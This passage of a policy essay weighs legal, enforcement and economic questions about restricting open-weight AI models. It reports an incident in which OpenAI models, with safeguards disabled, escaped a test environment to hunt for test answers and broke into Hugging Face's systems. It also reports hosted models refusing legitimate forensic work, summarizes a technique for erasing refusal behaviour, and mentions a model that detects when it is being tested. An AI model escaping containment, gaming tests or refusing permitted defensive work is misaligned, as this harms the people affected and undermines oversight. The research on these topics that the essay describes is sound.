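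The right to receive information protects a model's answers more clearly than its weights. Someone who can't download a model may still get the same answers from a hosted version. They would lose privacy, the ability to modify the model and the assurance that nobody will withdraw it. Those losses are real, but they mostly concern control over a tool rather than access to information.

Advocates have made the speech argument against several kinds of rule. EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls of the 1990s, opposes export controls on language models, arguing that people need such tools to express themselves. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate the use of open models as well as their publication. Critics of California's vetoed SB 1047 made similar claims, but Lawfare's *AI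 Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the constitutional objection "quite weak", though its writers disagreed about the bill itself.

A developer has a fair chance of persuading a court that publishing weights for research deserves some protection, especially where *Junger* or *Corley* is binding. The claim that weights deserve as much protection as a newspaper is much less likely to succeed.

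### Three rules in court

How much this matters depends on the rule.

| Rule | If weights are not speech | If publishing weights is speech |
|---|---|---|
| License to publish | Almost certainly valid | A prior restraint, with the level of scrutiny depending on its criteria |
| Ban on hosting foreign models | Almost certainly valid | Probably intermediate scrutiny if it targets security flaws, strict if it targets political views |
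| Duty to report test results | Lenient review for facts, possibly strict for opinions | The same |

A licensing requirement based only on training compute would probably be content-neutral, since it would apply regardless of what a model communicates. The government would then have to show that the requirement did not burden far more publishing than necessary. That could be difficult if the threshold covered old, harmless models such as Llama 3.1 405B and missed more dangerous ones.

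A license based on capability tests would fit the danger better but could face stricter review in court. Refusing to license a model because it explains how to make a pathogen looks content-based, since the government's concern is what people would learn from it. Refusing to license a model because it can break into computers on its own looks more like the rule in *Corley*. The biological rule might still survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a standard stricter than intermediate scrutiny to a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, and upheld the ban.

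If the United States banned hosting Kimi K3, the First Amendment rights at stake would be those of American hosts and users, because its developer, Moonshot AI, has none as a foreign company abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. A ban justified on the grounds that Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions would be open to challenge under that precedent.

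A ban justified by security would have a better chance in court. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and relied on the government's fear that China could collect data on some 170 million Americans. That fear doesn't apply to weights running on an American company's servers. The government would have to rely on the risk of hidden backdoors instead, and explain why testing or limits on sensitive uses would not be enough.

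A duty to report test results forces the developer to speak, so its validity doesn't depend on whether weights are speech. Courts have been lenient when the government requires businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, under a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. They have been stricter when it requires businesses to give opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of two California laws, one making social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech and the other making online businesses assess how their services might harm children. A state law that requires developers to publish their scores on a hacking test is therefore more likely to be upheld than one that requires their opinion on whether their model could cause a catastrophe.

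### Building safeguards into a license

Congress may want to license some releases before any court decides whether weights are speech. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) warned the Commerce Department that the First Amendment might require it to tailor any rules on open models. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

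These protections make practical sense. If Congress created a license without them and a court later held that weights are speech, the whole licensing system might collapse, perhaps just as a dangerous model was about to be released. The protections would be useful even if weights turned out not to be speech, because developers would still need deadlines and fair hearings.

The standard model for such protections comes from film censorship. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, deliberately showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors, even though the state conceded that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set out three requirements for a licensing system of this kind:

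1. The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected. The exhibitor doesn't have to prove that it is acceptable.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue a license or go to court to stop the film. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo.
3. The court must decide promptly.

If these requirements applied to weights, an agency might have 30 days to test a model. It would then have to approve the release or ask a judge to block it, and the judge would have another 30 days to rule. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could publish.

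Existing and proposed powers fall short of *Freedman* to different degrees. An export-control letter takes effect immediately, and the 2018 export law blocks most of the usual ways to challenge BIS in court. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to produce evidence for an emergency order, but the developer usually could not challenge the order in court until it was final. Anthropic's leaked draft comes closest, because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model.

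Even if weights are speech, a licensing system may not need all the procedural safeguards that *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) required for film censorship. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system for events in parks did not need them, as long as officials had clear standards and applicants could go to court. A license based purely on training compute might be treated the same way, but one that let officials refuse a model because of what it could tell people probably would not be.

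The full safeguards also create a problem that film censors never faced, because censors could watch a film in an afternoon, while a proper test of biological risk may take months and still be inconclusive. If the agency has to prove its case within 60 days, many uncertain cases will end in an irreversible release. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring developers to give evaluators access during training, so that much of the testing is done before the 30 days begin.

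## Enforcement after publication and across borders

A license requirement can survive a court challenge and still achieve little if people can get stolen weights or an equally capable foreign model. The case for restricting release depends on its fifth premise, that a restriction would withhold dangerous help for long enough to matter.

One way to test this premise is to estimate how long a rule delays access to a given level of capability. The delay runs from the day a developer would have published a model to the day an equally capable one is available from someone the rule does not reach.

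### Estimating the delay

Suppose the best unrestricted supplier is L months behind the restricted developer, and the restricted weights leak early with probability p. If a leak wipes out the whole delay, then:

expected delay ≈ (1 − p) × L

The table below is illustrative. Its six-month lag is near the middle of estimates of how far the best open models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones. The fifteen-month figure and the leak probabilities are assumptions.

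| Rule | Restricted model | Best unrestricted supplier | L (months) | p | Expected delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US only | No better than the best Chinese open model | China | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| US only | As good as the best closed models | China | 6 | 10% | 5.4 |
| US and China | As good as the best closed models | Another country | 15 | 10% | 13.5 |
| US and China, with fifty laboratories holding the weights | As good as the best closed models | Another country | 15 | 40% | 9 |

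A US-only rule gains nothing if Chinese developers have already published equally capable models, which is roughly the case now. For example, Amazon's open model Ergo trails the best closed models by about three months more than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro does, so blocking it would probably have denied attackers very little. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that restricting American open models would not slow Chinese progress and would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models, which already account for 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face. A US-only rule would delay attackers by several months only if an American company wanted to publish a model as strong as the best closed ones.

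The June 2026 export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a similar weakness, although both models were closed. The US government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, but *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

The formula treats a leak as all or nothing, but a leak becomes more likely the longer a model has to stay secret. If the risk is 5% a month, the average wait for a leak is 20 months, so a rule can't gain more time than that on average, however far behind the other suppliers are.

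These delays also don't add up. If a government blocks ten models in a row and a foreign developer matches each one six months later, open models stay six months behind throughout, so defenders always have a six-month head start. A browser maker can fix a flaw and distribute the patch well within that time, but replacing a hospital's old equipment or preparing for a new pathogen can take years. Some attackers will not wait, because they can buy resold access to closed models.

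### The LLaMA leak

The best-known failed attempt to restrict access to a model's weights involved Meta's first LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People downloading a torrent fetch pieces of the file from one another, so there is no central server to switch off.

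Meta asked websites to remove copies of the weights, and some did. In March the code-hosting site GitHub took down a tool for downloading them after Meta sent it a copyright notice, but the weights remained available by torrent. By the middle of March, a programmer had the smallest version of the model running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had spent less than $600 fine-tuning it to follow instructions. In July Meta published the weights of the next model, Llama 2, for almost anyone who accepted its terms.

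Without the leak, the delay would still have been only about three months, because a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon-40B, a roughly comparable model, in late May. The leak cut the delay to about a week.

Meta had given LLaMA to many outsiders, which made a leak likely. The risk grows quickly with the number of people who hold a copy. If each of fifty laboratories has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. That probability, shown in the last row of the table, would reduce the delay expected from the rule by a third. A developer that keeps the only copy on its own servers should face a lower risk, though hackers or its own employees could still take the weights. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* warns that thieves and intermediaries would undermine controls on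 models, as they already undermine controls on chips.

### What the encryption controls achieved

Encryption provides the longest record of a government trying to keep software from crossing borders. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for most foreigners. Each added bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so the American version had 2^88 times as many possible keys, or about 3 × 10^26.

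In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program with strong encryption. Friends posted it online, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. His supporters later printed the source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

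The encryption keys that export rules permitted became too weak to be much use. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to break a message protected by Netscape's 40-bit encryption in about eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days.

Foreign companies also supplied encryption that US companies were restricted from exporting. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. In January 2000 the US government lifted most of the restrictions and let companies sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a technical review.

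The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption abroad. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, and for years people outside the United States often got the weak kind, which presumably helped American intelligence agencies. But anyone determined to have strong encryption could get it. This is discouraging for rules against misuse, because the people those rules most need to stop are determined. The weak encryption also outlasted the policy, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using export-grade keys.

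Open-weight models resemble PGP in two ways. People can copy the files across borders at almost no cost, and nobody can retrieve every copy. Most users also need only one good product, which can come from a foreign supplier that the rule doesn't cover.

The comparison with PGP is less convincing on the cost of making a model. One programmer could write PGP from published mathematics, whereas a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $170 million at DeepSeek's cost per operation, excluding staff and failed attempts. Few organizations can afford this, so a rule on the largest models has to cover only a handful of developers.

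Running a model can also be expensive. PGP worked on an ordinary home computer, while Kimi K3 needs a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or similar hardware. Strong encryption from the 1990s can still protect a message today, so a foreign user needed to get it only once. An open model, however, becomes less useful for attacks as defenders fix the flaws it can find. Attackers will then want the next model, which gives a government another chance to delay them.

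### Websites that store the weights and companies that run them

Once weights are public, a government can most easily act against the website that hosts them. Hugging Face is an American company, so a US order could require it to remove Kimi K3's official page and many of the republished copies from its site. Hugging Face could find exact duplicates by comparing hashes, but compressing the model or changing a single weight gives it a new hash. The order would not bind Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

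Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says that people share weights through torrents, and that a company can run them in a data center with no outside connection, where regulators would struggle to tell which model it was using. A takedown would therefore discourage a criminal much less than a bank whose lawyers forbid unofficial downloads.

Companies that run models for others are a better control point, at least for the largest models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments abandon export controls that fail and pay more attention to firms that provide access to models. A provider that sells access to Kimi K3 can monitor its customers, whereas a cloud company that rents out whole servers knows who is paying and how many chips they rent, but usually not which model they have loaded.

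A criminal gang could afford to rent such a server. In late November 2026 a B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour, according to a price index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Eight of them would cost about $58 an hour, or $1,380 a day. Having to identify itself to the cloud company might stop the gang, so a rule requiring cloud companies to verify their customers would matter more than the price. But the gang could use a false identity or find a host in a country without such a rule.

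### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chip controls can act earlier, by slowing development of the next model. The United States already required a license to send advanced chips to Chinese companies, wherever they planned to use them. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in someone else's data center in another country. In early November, Hess reported that Moonshot AI was looking for such a deal in Europe (*Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026).

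A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that they know will give a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo access to a "significant" amount of computing power. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is in one of those countries. BIS will decide applications case by case.

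The data center itself needs a license if it starts serving such a customer later. A data center that was serving one before the rule has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the required reports are filed.

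Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 16,000:

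12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3 on chips of about the same speed. It could have done this with 750 chips in about five months. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model of V3's size without exceeding the threshold. A run of 10^26 operations at the same pace would take about 13 years.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that share work over a network. If a company rented 700 chips at each of five sites and linked them to train one model, the sites would count together. The company could still use the sites separately to run copies of a finished model.

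The rule does not directly address misuse of models that are already public. Someone who rents eight chips to attack a hospital with Kimi K3 is far below the threshold. The rule also moves American policy further from controlling weights, because it formally removes control number 4E091, the abandoned control on closed models. BIS would have to write a new control to require licenses for weights again.

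### The effect on Moonshot AI

Moonshot AI was short of chips before the rule. When it launched Kimi K3 in July, demand neared its capacity within 48 hours and it suspended new subscriptions (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*). Eight days later it published the weights, which let other companies serve the model on their own chips. A chip shortage therefore limits what a developer can train much more than how many people can use a model whose weights it has published.

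The rule seems to have quickly affected Moonshot AI's plans. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that, in the week the US announced the rule, the company dropped a $150 million agreement to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. At $7.19 an hour, that sum would pay for about 21 million hours on a B300, one of the Blackwell chips. Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a seventh as many hours, on much slower chips.

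Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. To see how this could affect L, suppose each release brings the company to within three months of the best closed models, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and that it then falls another month behind each month until its next release. Its average lag would be six months with releases six months apart, and nine months with releases a year apart. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also reports a possible lag of up to nine months.

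If all Chinese developers slowed down this much, the US-only rule in the table would gain 8.1 months instead of 5.4. Chip limits therefore make release limits more effective by slowing the suppliers that a release rule can't reach.

It is too early to measure this in releases. The rule is weeks old, existing services have until February to get licenses, and the forecasts come from unnamed sources. Z.ai's experience suggests the effects will be mixed. The Business Times reports that its next flagship, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, missed a planned November release partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The chip rule could now push it into 2027. But on November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times that size. At 4 bits per weight, 750 billion weights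 take 375 gigabytes. If shortages push developers toward smaller models, and they publish the weights, more people will be able to run them without a large host.

Companies can also get around the rule. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that another company had operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center on Alibaba's behalf. The rule covers indirect access and requires data centers to check who owns their customers, but an intermediary can hide that ownership. Some banned chips may already be in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report on documents showing a deal for 32 such servers, though Moonshot AI disputes the documents.

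### Why small models escape

None of these controls does much to restrict the use of small models. Someone who runs Gemma 4 E4B on a laptop doesn't need a cloud account or any unusual chips. A government could remove the official download, but it would have no company to approach about the copies.

Chip limits hardly affect the training of small models either. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations. At DeepSeek's efficiency, this would take 750 H200 chips about a month and cost roughly $1.2 million. Hundreds of companies and universities could afford that, so L would be short even if the United States and China both restricted such models.

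Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing power, so small models are unlikely to stay harmless. If a government found that a small model had a dangerous ability, it would have to act before the model's release, by keeping the relevant material out of the training data or by stopping publication.

### What a shared rule would need

The table suggests that a rule covering both the United States and China could gain much more time than a US-only rule. The two countries would first have to agree on which models to cover. China's October draft and the FRONTIER Act both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, but the draft mainly protects valuable technology, while the American bill addresses catastrophic harm. A shared rule would need a common test for danger and an agreement to keep any model that failed it unpublished.

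Checking compliance would be easier in one respect than under most arms agreements, because a developer can't secretly publish a model for the whole world the way a country can hide a missile. It would be harder to tell a real leak from a deliberate release, since a company could use an anonymous account to post weights it had promised to withhold. Each government would also want to know that the other was testing models honestly, without handing over its own companies' weights.

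A waiting period would be simpler to verify. The two countries could require developers to offer any model above the threshold as a hosted service for, say, 90 days before publishing the weights. Anyone could check compliance by comparing the two release dates, and both governments could test the model in the meantime, provided the developer let them fine-tune it.

China would also need a reason to agree to a limit on publishing, because its companies win foreign users by giving models away and would lose more than American companies with stronger closed models. Washington could offer access to chips. BIS decides applications under the November rule case by case, so it could approve rented computing for a Chinese developer that submitted to testing before release. BIS has not proposed this, and the rule has so far made relations worse. China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures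 two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

An essay in Lawfare rejects the assumption that the United States can't risk regulating AI because China will not. The essay is right that China also regulates AI, and American regulation may be worthwhile whatever China does. But Chinese rules that allow most open releases do not increase the delay.

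Other countries could undo an agreement between the two. Tech Policy Press' *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul* warns that broad controls may lead developers to work under whichever country's rules suit them, and leave governments knowing less about where models go. The number of possible suppliers will also grow. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that costs $170 million to train today will cost about $28 million in a year and under $5 million in two. A two-country rule would therefore only delay the spread of a particular ability, however well both governments enforced it.

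Encryption is a precedent for a wider agreement. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with military uses, agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But each member decided how to apply the agreement, China was not a member, and software in the public domain was exempt. The members dropped the 64-bit limit two years later. A similar exemption for published weights would exclude the releases that a rule on open models would need to cover.

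The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither government has announced a commitment on open weights, a common threshold or a waiting period. The incident channel could be useful if one country found a dangerous ability in a model that a company in the other was about to publish, but a warning after publication would only help defenders prepare.

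## What restriction would cost

A rule that keeps attackers from getting a model also withholds it from everyone else. Opponents of restriction argue that users would pay more, that defenders and researchers would lose tools they need, and that other countries would have to rely on companies that can cut off their access. How much each group would lose depends on what it could use instead, just as the marginal risk of a release depends on what attackers already have. Models that people have already downloaded would keep working, so most of the losses would start small and grow as those models became outdated.

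### What users save

The most detailed estimate of what open models are worth to their users comes from Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They used 14 weeks of data from the marketplace OpenRouter in the summer of 2025. For each closed model, they looked every week for an open model that scored higher on a standard test and cost less, and where one existed, they calculated what customers would have saved by switching. The savings came to between 57% and 80% of all spending on the platform, depending on the test and how they matched the models. Applying the median, 71%, to an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025 gives $24.8 billion in potential savings.

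That figure is money that customers could have saved but didn't, so a rule against open models would not have taken it from them. A second calculation in the same paper comes closer to the cost of a restriction. Nagle and Yue calculated that if the people who used open models had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, they would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more over the year, or at most 3.5% of what the whole market spent.

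The second figure is probably too low, because it assumes that closed developers would have charged the same prices without open competitors. In September 2025, 16 companies were competing to host DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Anthropic, Amazon and Google all sold Claude Sonnet 4, but at the same price. Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens that summer, and closed ones $1.86. Nagle and Yue think the cheap models probably hold down the price of the expensive ones. If closed developers could have charged 5% more without open competitors, customers would have paid about $1.7 billion extra, which is more than the direct estimate. The direct estimate also leaves out models that people fine-tune or run on their own machines, and it extrapolates from a platform with less than 1% of the market.

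The estimate is also out of date. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 62% of the tokens on OpenRouter in the week of January 19, 2026, and 23% in the week of July 20. Their traffic nearly tripled over that period, but traffic to all other models grew more than fifteenfold. Some of those other models are also closed, but the same calculation would almost certainly give a larger cost today.

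The best reply is that some closed models are also cheap. Taboga compares the cost of running one large set of tests on several models. The open GLM-5.2 cost $712 and xAI's closed Grok 4.5 cost $640, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $3,443 and Fable 5 cost $5,631. A business that lost GLM-5.2 could have moved to Grok and paid about 10% less, assuming Grok did the job as well. But a cheap closed alternative will exist only while some closed developer wants to compete on price, and open models are part of the reason to do so.

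Many customers also seem to care more about other things than price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Because the study compares different models, it is weak evidence of what would happen if the cheapest ones disappeared. Large savings do lead some customers to switch. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

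### What the adoption figures count

People on both sides cite figures ranging from 17% to 60% for how widely Chinese open models have spread. Hugging Face (2026) counts downloads from its own site. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports the share of text that American companies process with Chinese models on one marketplace, OpenRouter.

| Chinese share | Of what | When | Source |
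|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | All downloads | August 2024 to August 2025 | The Decoder |
| 41% | Downloads from Hugging Face | The year before March 2026 | Hugging Face |
| 44% | Downloads of models in their first year | 2025 | The Decoder |
| Over 30%, at times 46% | Traffic on OpenRouter | Weekly from February 2026 | The Decoder |
| About 60% | Tokens used by US companies on OpenRouter | Around July 2026 | eWeek |

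The 17% and 41% figures cover different periods, which explains some of the gap, but how they treat models with no clear home country may explain more. By Hugging Face's count, models from individuals and groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads from the site. Excluding those downloads would raise a country's share from 20% to about 40%.

Download counts also don't show how many people use a model, because automated systems fetch the same small models repeatedly. The 200 most popular models account for nearly half of all downloads. OpenRouter's figures are better evidence of real work, because customers pay for most of the usage. But its customers are mainly developers who chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most businesses. The 60% figure therefore can't be read as Chinese models' share of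 American companies' AI work.

The figures do show that a restriction on Chinese models would affect many American businesses. Most of them would lose access to a hosted service rather than a model file they run themselves. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* found that many startups pay hosting companies to run the models so that their data stays in the United States.

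### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The most frequently cited example of what defenders would lose comes from a July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. The intruder uploaded a dataset that exploited two flaws in how the company processes such files to run code on one of its servers. The intruder then collected credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that an AI agent had carried out the whole attack but that the company did not know which model was behind it.

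Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and searched for the answers to their test. Uren explains that OpenAI had switched off their safeguards to measure their abilities better.

After an intrusion, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The models "refused a large part of that work", according to the company's later report, quoted by Fortune (2026). The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone launching one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken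 days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company, whereas using a hosted model would have meant sending them to an outside provider.

This is evidence that open models help defenders. It comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, but Anthropic's refusals are undisputed, and Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

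The harm a restriction would have done is harder to estimate. If a rule had kept GLM-5.2, then about a month old, off the internet, the staff could have tried an older open model such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but nobody has published a test of how much slower that would have been. An American rule on releases would not have affected GLM-5.2, because its developer, Z.ai, is Chinese. A ban on using Chinese models would have left an American company to investigate an attack by American models without the best tool it could run itself.

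### Research that needs the weights

Some AI safety research requires access to a model's internal workings, which researchers can't get by sending questions to a hosted model. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found a single pattern of activity that largely controlled whether it refused. Erasing the pattern stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

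The result helped people who strip safeguards as well as people who study them. Erasing the pattern takes no further training, and many of the shared unrestricted models were made this way. A restriction that ended such research would therefore have some benefit, though not much now that the method is public.

Other experiments need less access. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Without the weights, they could observe how the model behaved but not what had changed inside it. A few months later Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in an open model with 14 billion parameters. They located a pattern of activity associated with the bad behavior and suppressed the behavior by removing it.

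The two studies that relied on weights used models with 72 billion parameters or fewer, which a high threshold would not cover. Under such a threshold, researchers would lose the chance to look inside the strongest models, which matters for behavior that appears mainly in those models. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, often recognized that it was being tested, and outside researchers can't examine how it does so.

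### How much vetted access could replace

Closed developers could meet some of these needs by loosening restrictions for approved users. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak already give leading security firms and researchers access to advanced models for finding software flaws, according to Uren. If Hugging Face had belonged to a program that relaxed safeguards for investigators, it might not have needed GLM-5.2.

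However, it would have had to join before the attack. An organization that applies while an intruder is moving through its network may wait days for someone to verify that it is not the intruder. Large technology companies can join in advance, but a small hospital or a town council probably won't. Their suppliers could join on their behalf, which would solve part of the problem.

Vetted access also doesn't keep sensitive data in-house. Many customers would accept a developer's contractual promise not to keep the logs it receives, but some could not, such as a defense laboratory whose network has no outside connection.

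A developer could let outside researchers run experiments on its own servers, where they could read and change a model's internal activity without taking a copy of the weights. They could then run most of the experiments above on the strongest models, which open weights don't currently allow because those models are closed. But the developer would choose who gets access and could see what they were working on. Other scientists would need the same permission to check the results, and the developer might have retired the model by then. Vetted access therefore suits projects that a developer welcomes better than those that might embarrass it.

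Vetted access could replace open weights for much of the defensive work done by large organizations, but for less of the work done by small ones. It is a poor substitute for open weights in independent research unless someone other than the developer decides who gets access.

### Models that nobody can switch off

Governments outside the United States and China have a different reason to value open weights. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, finds that most countries seeking "AI sovereignty" want to make their own choices and worry about depending on foreign companies and governments, but don't expect to build everything themselves. When Washington's June order led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5, the main reaction abroad was alarm that the United States had a "kill switch", not concern about what the model could do.

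A developer cannot remotely shut off a model once someone has downloaded its weights. A ministry in Brazil could fine-tune an open model on Portuguese-language records, run it in a government data center and keep using it through a dispute with Washington or Beijing. A model weaker than the best available would be good enough for much of the ministry's work.

But open weights give a country less independence than this suggests. The ministry would still need chips, and the American rule of November 2026 requires a license to export advanced ones to Brazil. The ministry could keep running its existing servers but might not be able to replace them or add more. To benefit much from open weights, a country also needs engineers who can run a large model, and Stanford FSI finds that many national plans lack the money and expertise to carry them out.

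Opponents of American restrictions add that if the United States stops supplying open models, the rest of the world will use Chinese ones. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how this shift could reinforce itself. Low prices and open weights attract users, their use helps developers improve the models, and better models attract more users. Building on a model also makes it harder to switch to another. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, according to The Decoder.

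Most of this shift happened while US law did not limit open releases. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 leading open models, found that downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American ones in the summer of 2025. Chinese companies were publishing more good models. A restriction could still make the shift worse by removing the remaining American alternatives. Fortune (2026) reports that people downloaded Google's models 418 million times and Meta's 227 million times in 2026 up to mid-August, while Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months.

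The argument also assumes that China will keep publishing. Its draft export controls promise nearly automatic licenses for open releases, but the government could make those licenses harder to get. The effect of an American restriction would then be quite different:

| | China keeps publishing | China also restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign users | Switch to Chinese models | Keep old models, or turn to French, Korean or other suppliers |
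| American influence | Falls | Changes little relative to China's |
| Delay for attackers | Little or none | Possibly a year or more |

How much users abroad would lose from restriction depends on whether Chinese models of equal quality stay available. If they do, users lose a choice of supplier but can still run their own model. If they don't, users lose much more, but so do attackers. Critics of restriction often argue both that it would be useless, because China will publish anyway, and that it would deprive the world of open models, but these claims can't both be fully true.

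If both large suppliers withdrew, smaller ones would soften the loss. France has Mistral, and South Korea has chosen five organizations to build competitive national models, according to Hugging Face. Governments worried about dependence would have more reason to fund such projects, but the projects would take time to catch up.

### The July letter and who signed it

On July 24, 2026, amid reports that the Trump administration might restrict open models, a group of American technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a joint letter defending such models. More than 200 companies and organizations have signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Critics of the expected restrictions thought they would hurt American innovation, according to *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight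 models* (Chow, 2026).

The signatories ask for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets and testing tools. They oppose "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" and want lawmakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. They concede that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace.

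The letter does not explain when a restriction would stop being premature. Its signatories favor protections based on "real and demonstrated harms", a sensible standard for products a company can recall. For open weights, this standard means waiting until a model has caused harm, when nobody can withdraw it.

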